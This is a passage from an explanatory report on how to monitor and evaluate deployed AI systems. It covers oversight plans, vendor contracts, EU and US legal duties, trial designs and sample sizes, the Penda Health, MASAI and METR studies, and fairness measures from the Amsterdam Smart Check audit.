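| Telling people | On the day of a hold, the applicant gets a letter explaining that a scoring tool selected the application, what the investigator is checking and how to ask for a review by a person. |
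| Putting it right | After a wrongful hold, the city pays the arrears within five working days, plus €20 for each week of delay and any late-rent charges. Nobody has to apply for this. If a fault affected many people, staff use the log to find and contact all of them. |

The first alarm level allows for chance. With about 300 holds in three months, the share of wrongful ones could easily move by 5 or 6 percentage points even if nothing had changed, so an alarm set at 61% would often go off needlessly. Chance has a larger effect in small groups. A group making up 5% of applicants would have only about 18 wrongful holds in six months, so an alarm there should prompt someone to read the cases before anyone concludes that the tool is biased.

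It is important to name the person who will review the system. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that have to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart. The IAPP says proper evidence consists of a named reviewer, a statement of that person's authority, when they must step in, how they escalate a problem, and a record of what happened.

A plan can also look thorough and still leave out the people the system harms. Ho and colleagues examined the measures that the US Department of Homeland Security reported for its Automated Targeting System, which flags travellers and cargo as potential threats. The measures included uptime, the value of drugs seized and the number of travellers denied boarding. The department beat its target on every measure, but none covered accuracy or false positives, so a traveller wrongly denied boarding would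 have counted as a success.

Managers may also choose targets they can meet. The US Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023 but took 218. Its target for 2025 was 215 days. The person who would be held accountable if an alarm went off should not set its threshold alone.

### What the developer and the deployer owe each other

The contract has to require the developer and the city to share evidence of failures, because neither has much reason to volunteer evidence of its own. The developer knows what data it used to train the model, what the model predicts, when the model changed and what went wrong for other customers, while the city knows who applied, whose money it held and who won an appeal. If a model update doubled the number of wrongful holds, the developer couldn't see the increase and the city might not know the cause.

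The developer should agree to:

- put a version number on every output, give 30 days' notice of any change, and keep the old version available so that the city can run both on the same applications;
- supply the logs in a form that the city can analyse, including after the contract ends;
- disclose what the model predicts, its test results by group and any serious problems at other customers;
- let the city, and evaluators of the city's choice, test the system and publish what they find.

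The city should agree to:

- use the tool only for the agreed purpose, and tell the developer when it changes the threshold or starts screening a new kind of applicant;
- record outcomes and send the developer agreed totals every quarter;
- report suspected faults within two working days, in enough detail for the developer to reproduce them.

European law covers only some of these preparations. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires developers to collect data on how high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. But *Chapter IX*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes these data as ones that "may be provided by deployers", which is weaker than a duty to hand over outcome records.

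A customer can easily sign away the right to test an AI system. Ho and colleagues describe a start-up that offered its AI platform to a prominent American law school on terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee, yet it got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations.

US federal agencies have more protection. A 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, requires contracts to support ongoing monitoring and regular independent evaluation. It also forbids terms that stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tested its system and with what results. Ho and colleagues want the government to clarify that this protection also covers sharing that information with outside evaluators the agency has hired. They also want clauses that prohibit testing to be unenforceable wherever a system affects people's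 rights or safety.

A small charity may have to accept a vendor's standard terms or go without the system. Unless those terms forbid it, the charity can still run its own test cases through the system and study the answers. The OMB, the White House budget office, suggests this to agencies that have no access to the underlying model. It also suggests sending test data to the vendor and getting the results back, which relies on the vendor's honesty.

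### Privacy and cost

Linking scores, appeals, ethnicity and disability creates a sensitive file on people who are asking for help. The city can replace names with codes and store the key elsewhere. It can keep the ethnicity and disability data out of reach of both the caseworkers and the tool. It can also send the developer only totals, leaving out any group small enough for someone in it to be recognised. A voluntary survey of a sample of applicants would be even less intrusive, but those who decline may differ from those who answer.

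Deployers in the EU gained a legal basis for such checks in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI, added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

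No other party may receive or access the data, which protects applicants but makes an outside audit harder. An auditor might have to write the analysis for city staff to run, and then see only the totals. Article 4a also does not require anyone to look for bias.

Deleting data too early is also a risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs at six months, but an appeal may take longer. The city should keep at least the application number, score and model version until the last appeal is over.

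Some parts of the plan take little money or staff time. If each random check takes three hours, 20 a month take 60 hours, less than half of one investigator's time. Starting the tool in half the offices first costs little if the city was already going to train staff office by office. Linking the databases will probably cost more.

Ho and colleagues suggest matching the evaluation effort to the stakes. Every AI system would get basic performance figures, vendors could do most of the continuous quality checks, and agencies would reserve randomised trials for high-stakes, high-priority projects. Even this approach needs staff, and the US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five who work full time on evaluation.

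### Who should judge the results

The city's own analysts understand the data, have access to all of it and can respond to an alarm within a day. But they work for the managers who bought the tool, who may not welcome the news that buying it was a mistake. A reviewer elsewhere in the organisation helps, provided that those managers don't control the reviewer's career.

An outside auditor has less reason to protect the tool but may not get access to its data. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe this trade-off and offer evaluators interview questions and a scoring guide. They tried both on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They call the results early evidence. They define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the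 system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. They note that standard training and accreditation for AI auditors have barely begun.

It would be safer for the city's audit office, rather than the vendor, to choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee. Ho and colleagues cite a field experiment in India in which pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. Yet Ho and colleagues also suggest that agencies could require AI vendors to hire the outside evaluators, which would let the company with the most to lose choose its own evaluator.

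Regulators can compel companies to provide what auditors can only request. Under the digital omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order access to a system, make a company keep its data, inspect its premises and fine it. These powers mainly cover systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. But a regulator has many systems to watch, and its job is to check compliance with the law. A tool can comply and still produce worse results, for example by paying people later than the caseworkers did.

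Public evaluators are also exposed to politics. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, which completed more than 120 evaluations for federal agencies from 2015 onwards, no longer exists.

The plan would probably work best if the city's analysts ran it from month to month and an outside auditor recalculated the main figures from the raw logs once a year. The regulator could then use its powers if the city or the developer refused access.

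### Legal duties to monitor, as of December 2026

The main EU duties on deployers, in Article 26 of the AI Act, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus postponed them. Once the duties apply, deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them according to the developer's instructions. If deployers have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

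| Type of high-risk system | Article 26 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. The city's tool, launched in 2026 and left unchanged, would have until August 2030 to comply.

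Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Article 72, which covers monitoring by developers, is in a chapter that the omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It can have little effect yet, because developers must check that their systems continue to comply with requirements that only start in 2027 or 2028. The European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act required a binding template by February 2026.

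Even when the two articles are fully in force, neither will require anyone to find out whether applicants are better off than they were under the old process. Deployers will monitor what the developer's instructions specify, and developers will monitor compliance.

The US memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025, goes further in this respect. It covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Before launch, a federal agency must test the system and write an assessment that compares its expected benefit with the existing process. This nearly requires a baseline, but a qualitative comparison is enough.

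After launch, the agency must carry out "ongoing monitoring for performance and potential adverse impacts" (quoted by the consultancy ML Strategies, 2025). It must also offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

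The memorandum does not bind states, cities or companies, and it has broad exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, although a pilot is the easiest time to set up a comparison group. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The Department of Homeland Security's updated AI directive lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, even a ban on a particular use, and experts have warned about this, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

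Agencies can also interpret the categories narrowly. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category requiring stricter risk management, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports.

Any administration can rewrite or withdraw a memorandum, but Ho and colleagues at Stanford argue that older and broader US public law already supplies the mandate to evaluate AI. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, choose a balanced set of indicators and compare results with the goals. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan evaluations of significant programmes, and a high-impact AI system could count as one. Procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes and tests, and require contractors to keep evidence that their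 product meets the contract's standards. Although nobody wrote these rules with AI in mind, they apply to the AI that agencies buy or use in their programmes.

Evidence from Ho and colleagues also shows how little the mandate has achieved. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024, but its evaluation plan for 2025 mentions none of them. Ho and colleagues found no mention of AI evaluation in the latest plans of seven other agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Department of Justice. The laws let agencies decide which programmes are significant and which measures to report, so an agency can comply without evaluating any AI system. Ho and colleagues are right that officials need no new law to record a baseline or run a trial, but the existing law does little to make reluctant officials do either.

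## Estimating what the system changed

Suppose the city launches its benefits tool and finds a year later that the share of held applicants who were entitled to their money has fallen from 60% to 50%. The tool may have caused only part of that fall. If the share fell from 60% to 53% in a neighbouring city that never bought the tool, perhaps because the government issued a clearer application form, most of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

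Asking staff whether the tool helped does not solve the problem, because they have to imagine how the work would have gone without it, and people can be very bad at this.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The clearest evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI.

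Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The programmers misjudged the difference AI made, but they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

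Counting output would also have misled the researchers. Programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which would have looked like a large gain. Becker and colleagues instead fixed the tasks before randomising them and measured the time each one took.

The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. The programmers used tools from early 2025 on projects they knew well, which averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google trial of 96 engineers, which found that AI cut the time on one set task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

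Later self-reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. AI tools had improved much since the trial, so the true gain may well be large, but a survey cannot establish its size. Surveys are better suited to finding out where a tool hinders its users.

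### Four ways to build a comparison

To estimate what would have happened without the system, evaluators need a comparable group of people who did not get it. There are four common ways to find such a group, and the later ones rest on assumptions that are harder to defend.

In a **randomised trial**, the city randomly assigns applications to be screened either by the tool or by caseworkers as before. Since only chance separates the groups, any difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce is the tool's effect. This assumes that the groups stay comparable after assignment, that the city measures outcomes the same way for both, and that the treatment of one group does not affect the other. Warning signs are groups that differed at the start, more people dropping out of one group than the other, and caseworkers consulting the tool for the control group. The city should analyse people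 by the group they were assigned to, even if some caseworkers ignored the tool, because otherwise the comparison partly reflects which caseworkers chose to use it.

**Staggered rollout.** If every office will eventually get the tool, the city can randomise the order and compare offices that have it with those still waiting. The city has to assume that early and late offices would otherwise have changed in the same way, and that waiting offices do not alter their work in anticipation. If an office's results start to change before its launch date, one of these assumptions is probably wrong. The risk is much greater when managers volunteer for the early places, because the keenest offices may already have been improving. The analysis should also compare offices that have the tool only with those still waiting. If the tool's effect grows with practice, comparing new users with experienced ones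 can make a helpful tool look harmful.

**Comparison around a score threshold.** Applicants who score 69 and 70 on the city's tool are nearly identical, but only those at 70 have their payments held. A jump in rent arrears between the two scores is therefore probably an effect of the hold. This assumes that nothing else changes at 70 and that nobody can move a score across the threshold. If caseworkers re-enter data to spare applicants they feel sorry for, an unusual number of applications will score 69. A sudden change at 70 in something the hold can't affect, such as applicants' age, also suggests that the two groups aren't comparable.

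This design, known as regression discontinuity, estimates the effect of a hold on people near the threshold. It doesn't show how a hold affects someone who scores 95, or whether the tool chooses better than caseworkers did. An organisation can learn more by randomising above the threshold, if it is free to do so. The Swedish trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* invited women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI risk scores were in the top 6.9%. It gave an extra MRI scan to a random selection of those who agreed, so the comparison covers high scorers in general, not only borderline cases.

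**Comparison of trends between sites.** Without randomisation, the city can estimate the tool's effect by subtracting the neighbouring city's change from its own. In the opening example, a fall of 10 points minus a fall of 7 leaves a fall of 3 points. This method (difference-in-differences) allows the two cities to start at different levels, but assumes that their results would have changed by the same amount without the tool. The city can plot several years of earlier results to see whether the two moved in parallel before the launch. It can also repeat the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier. An "effect" at the fake date means that the cities were already diverging. Passing these checks is reassuring but proves little about the launch year, when a rent rise or a new manager could have affected only one city.

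### How many cases a trial needs

Serious harms are usually rare, so a trial may need a surprisingly large number of cases. For two equal groups, the standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases in each group, p₁ is the error rate without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5%, so if the tool made no difference, one trial in 20 would still appear to show a rise or fall in the error rate. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true fall is from p₁ to p₂, four trials in five will detect it.

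Suppose the city makes serious errors in 2% of cases and wants to be able to detect a fall to 1.5%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.014775) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

With 1,000 applications a month split evenly, the trial would take nearly 22 months. The number of cases needed depends most on the size of the fall, because the formula squares it. Detecting a fall to 1% takes about 2,300 cases per group, compared with about 46,000 for a fall to 1.75%.

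These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the city randomises caseworkers instead of applications, all of a careless caseworker's cases end up in the same group. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per caseworker and ρ measures how similar those cases' outcomes are. With 90 cases per caseworker and a ρ of 0.0056, the design effect is 1.5 and the city needs about 16,200 cases per group. If it randomised whole offices with 1,000 cases each and the same ρ, it would need about 71,000 per group. A trial with tens of thousands of cases can therefore be too small if they come from only a few offices.

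### Penda Health: fewer errors, but no clear change in patients' health

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years' training and a one-year internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

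Two studies have tested the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analyses a rollout in which Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later formal trial with patients' health as its main outcome.

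| | Rollout study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,347 patients analysed, 103 clinicians |
| Quality of care, judged from notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans |
| Patients' health | Not feeling better after eight days: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
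| Was the health difference statistically significant? | No | No |

The evidence on errors is fairly strong. In the rollout study, 108 physicians graded notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. Based on their ratings, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14.

But the physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end, the median note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. The largest improvement, 32%, was in errors in taking the patient's history, where better record-keeping would help most. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. When Korom and colleagues had AI models grade the notes, treatment errors fell by 19% to 22%, compared with 13% when physicians graded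 them. They suggest this may be because a language model had already checked the same notes during the visit. OpenAI funded the rollout study and took part in the analysis.

The rollout study's evidence on health was much weaker. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call, and some of their answers may reflect satisfaction more than health. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they got the medicine they wanted.

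The later trial followed up almost everyone and counted unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths as treatment failures. There were 102 failures in the AI group and 94 in the control group. After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction because the trial randomised clinicians, who were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, the Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If the AI group's patients were more often at clinics where treatment tends to fail, the raw totals would hide a benefit. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool.

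The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes no effect. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The trial also lost 61 patients in the AI group to follow-up, compared with 29 in the control group. Those 90 patients are few compared with the total of 9,347, but they equal nearly half the number of failures, which was 196.

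The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* quotes co-author Bilal Mateen as saying that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That number seems to fit hospitalisations and deaths better than treatment failures. By the formula above, detecting a 23% fall in treatment failures from a rate of 2% would take about 27,000 patients, or about 40,000 with Penda's design effect of 1.5. Detecting the same relative fall in hospitalisations and deaths, which affected only 0.4% of the control group, would take about 143,000 patients even without the design effect.

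All 36 users who answered a survey in Penda's rollout study said that the tool improved their care. One Penda clinician, Vyonne Njeri, told NPR that an alert had led to the discovery of a baby's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The alert may have helped that child a great deal. The trial does not contradict Njeri's account, because such cases could be too few to noticeably change an average over thousands of colds and fevers. But the trial does show that an organisation could not infer better average health from the survey or the error counts.

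### MASAI: as safe, with less work

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for the 105,934 women randomised between April 2021 and December 2022.

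The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had designed a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether the new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. They had set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval, 18% more, is just within it.

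The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse, but not the claim that it reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries The Lancet's announcement, nevertheless presents a 12% reduction as a finding. There were 82 cases with AI and 93 without. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of 13 or more in about a third of such trials. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, correctly describes the reduction as non-significant.

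The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% in the control group to 80.5% in the AI group, was statistically significant, but it is easy to misread because most of it comes from extra cancers found at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers, which appear later. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, while the AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

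Those extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the two years, in which case finding them early could save lives. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. The European panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to test this explanation, because they should find fewer cancers if it is right.

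Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in the trial's interim analysis, and 98.5% of healthy women in each group were correctly cleared. Saving that much specialist time without a substantial loss of safety is still a good reason to use the system. But the evidence covers one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the trial was not designed to show whether fewer women die.

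### When the control group learns, or refuses to do without

People learn from the tools they use. Before Penda's clinicians saw any advice, the first check of their notes came up red in 45% of visits at the start of the rollout study. By the end, this had fallen to 35% in the AI group. This learning is good for patients, but it makes the tool's effect harder to measure. If each clinician had alternated between weeks with and without the tool, the new habits would have carried over into the weeks without it, making the effect look smaller than it was. To avoid this, Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians instead of visits.

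Habits can also spread between colleagues. One clinician in the rollout study reported a "ripple effect on non users of AI". In the later trial, a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool. That trial began in the same network four days after the rollout study ended, so some of its control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. All of these would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

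Penda checked whether habits were spreading to the control group by running the tool silently for those clinicians and recording the signals they would have seen. If habits had been spreading widely, the control group's first checks would have improved too, but these checks stayed red in 45% to 50% of visits during the rollout study. An evaluator who does find spreading can randomise whole clinics, though this increases the design effect.

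A more serious problem arises when people no longer want to work without the tool. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers (with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). It regards both figures as unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

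The people and tasks missing from the study were probably those for which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than its estimates. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, assigning tasks instead of letting participants choose them, and randomising people instead of tasks. Randomising people would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might join if they could lose access to AI altogether. An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by running its trial at launch, before staff depend on the tool.

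### When the model changes during the trial

A developer may update the model halfway through a trial. The comparison is still fair if the control group continues alongside, but the result averages two versions that may work differently. The city could ask the developer not to change the model during the trial. Otherwise it should decide in advance to report results for each version separately, although each estimate will be less precise.

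Penda revised its instructions to the model and made the tool faster during the first month of the rollout study, and Korom and colleagues analysed that month separately. Treatment errors were 4% lower in that month, a difference that chance could explain, and 13% lower afterwards. The software had improved by then, but from the second month managers also coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The 13% is therefore the combined effect of the tool and a campaign to make people use it, so a clinic that buys only the software should expect a smaller reduction.

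When a newer version replaces an AI system after its trial, the trial's result may no longer apply. MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was almost unchanged (44.5% against 45.0%). The comparison suggests that the newer version is no worse at spotting cancers, but only a live study could show how radiologists respond to its scores.

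### When the average hides people who lose

A tool can improve the average and still harm a minority. Suppose the city's tool gets money to 900 applicants three days sooner and to 100 applicants 15 days later. The average wait falls by 1.2 days, so a trial that reported only the average would make the tool look successful.

Some of the people who lose may not appear in the main outcome at all. In Penda's rollout study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the other, so the better notes may have meant a longer wait for the next patient. (The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.)

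Trials often can't show who gains and who loses. Testing whether an effect differs between two equal halves of the sample takes about four times as many cases as detecting an average effect of the same size. An evaluator who tests 20 subgroups will probably find at least one "effect" by chance. It is better to choose a few groups before the trial, report the uncertainty for each, and look at the whole spread of waiting times as well as the average. Evaluators can compare groups only by characteristics that someone has recorded. MASAI reported that sensitivity rose across age groups and breast densities, but it had no data on ethnicity.

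### Are trials too slow?

Many developers object that a trial's results will be out of date by the time they arrive. MASAI began recruiting in 2021 and reported its main outcome in 2026. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o, but much stronger models were available by the time Agweyu and colleagues published the results, which they call a "temporal benchmark".

The trial itself need not take long. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their patients in 12 weeks and followed each one for 14 days. The journal received the paper five months after enrolment ended and took almost six more to accept it. An organisation that runs a trial for its own use can shorten the first delay and skip the second. If the outcome takes a long time to appear, it can publish early safety results, as MASAI did. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women gave cancer detection rates of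 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, which was enough to show that detection had not fallen. Early indicators can also stand in for a slow outcome if someone has checked that they predict it.

Some of a trial's findings also remain useful after the model is replaced. The Penda studies showed that clinicians ignored many red alerts until managers intervened, and that better notes did not lead to a large fall in treatment failures within two weeks. A stronger model might change both results, but anyone who expects that should have to provide evidence.

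The most practical way to estimate what a system changed is to make randomisation a routine part of its release. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests health AI before release, often ending with silent trials, pilots or staged rollouts. It treats monitoring health outcomes as a long-term goal. But a company that already releases a product in stages could randomise the order with little extra work and compare outcomes between the stages. A deployer could also keep a small random share of cases on the old process, so that each new version can be compared with the old process over the same period. Keeping cases on the old process is acceptable only while nobody knows which process is better, and the deployer should stop once the answer is clear.

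The objection is stronger for small products and rare harms. A charity with 500 users can't detect a half-point fall in serious errors however long it waits. Abrol and colleagues advise funders not to demand impact evaluations before a product works reliably and people use it. A system that decides thousands of benefit claims or screens thousands of patients usually handles enough cases for an evaluation. Waiting for the technology to settle may also make a trial harder. METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because participants in the control group will need more and more time to do the same work without it.

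## Comparing outcomes between groups of people

An *equity audit* checks whether a system's results differ between groups of people, and whether any difference is justified. Independent audits of public AI systems in real use are rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency. One exception is the audit of Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications.

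The city wanted Smart Check to send fewer applicants for investigation, and a higher share of those investigations to be justified. It also wanted the system to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An investigation can delay payments, and investigators may demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced.

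The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The city left out nationality, gender and age, but a model can still treat nationalities differently if the facts it uses vary with nationality.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model through a public records request. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge. The arrangement relied on the city's honesty, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the journalists saw no sign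 that anyone had altered the figures.

### Four ways to count wrong flags

The method and results are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The table below converts its percentages into counts per 1,000 applicants in each group, with some rounding.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and needed investigating (true positives) | 209 | 354 |
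| Flagged, but did not need it (false positives) | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but needed investigating (false negatives) | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and did not need it (true negatives) | 393 | 226 |

An auditor can use these counts to compare the groups in at least four ways, each of which expresses a different idea of fairness.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch | What equality would mean |
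|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% | Groups face the same amount of scrutiny |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | False positives ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | A flag is equally reliable for each group |
| False positive share | False positives ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% | Groups bear the same burden of needless investigations |
| False positive rate (FPR) | False positives ÷ everyone who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% | People with nothing wrong face the same risk |

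Lighthouse attributes these percentages to the city's original model but does not name the test data. They probably come from the city's first test on recent applications, because the non-Dutch false positive share is 29% higher than the Dutch one and Lighthouse reports a 30% gap for that test. However, the counts imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications needed investigating, which looks more like the old case files used to train the model. In either case, the four measures can be compared with each other because they all describe the same model.

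The model had a higher false discovery rate for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch person was more often wrong. But it had a much higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants. It flagged 177 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong, compared with 137 of the 530 Dutch applicants with nothing wrong. The two measures differ in this way because the model flagged far more non-Dutch people overall, and many of those flags were correct, which kept the false discovery rate down for that group.

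The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that no group would bear a disproportionate number of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions. Equalising the false positive share is defensible for a system that burdens the people it flags, but this measure makes the disparity look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged when the city counted everyone, and 70% more likely when it counted only people with nothing wrong. Even if both groups had a false positive share of 15%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would have a 37% risk of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong.

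The false positive rate seems closer to what most people would mean by a promise not to harass the innocent. But to calculate it, the auditor has to know which unflagged applications were in order, and few organisations check those.

Other systems need different measures. In the care-management programme that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, patients with high scores got extra help, so the main concern was sick patients whose scores were too low to get it.

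### Why the measures cannot all be equal

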